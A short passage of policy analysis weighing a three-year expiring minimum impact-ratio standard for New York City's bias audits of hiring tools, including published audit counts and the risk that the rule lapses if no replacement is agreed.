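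A standard with an expiry date would give applicants some protection now and reduce the risk of making a bad measure permanent. New York City could set a minimum impact ratio for three years, require auditors to publish the underlying counts, and use the results to decide whether to keep the minimum, change it or choose another measure. But if the city council could not agree on a replacement, the minimum would lapse even if it had worked.
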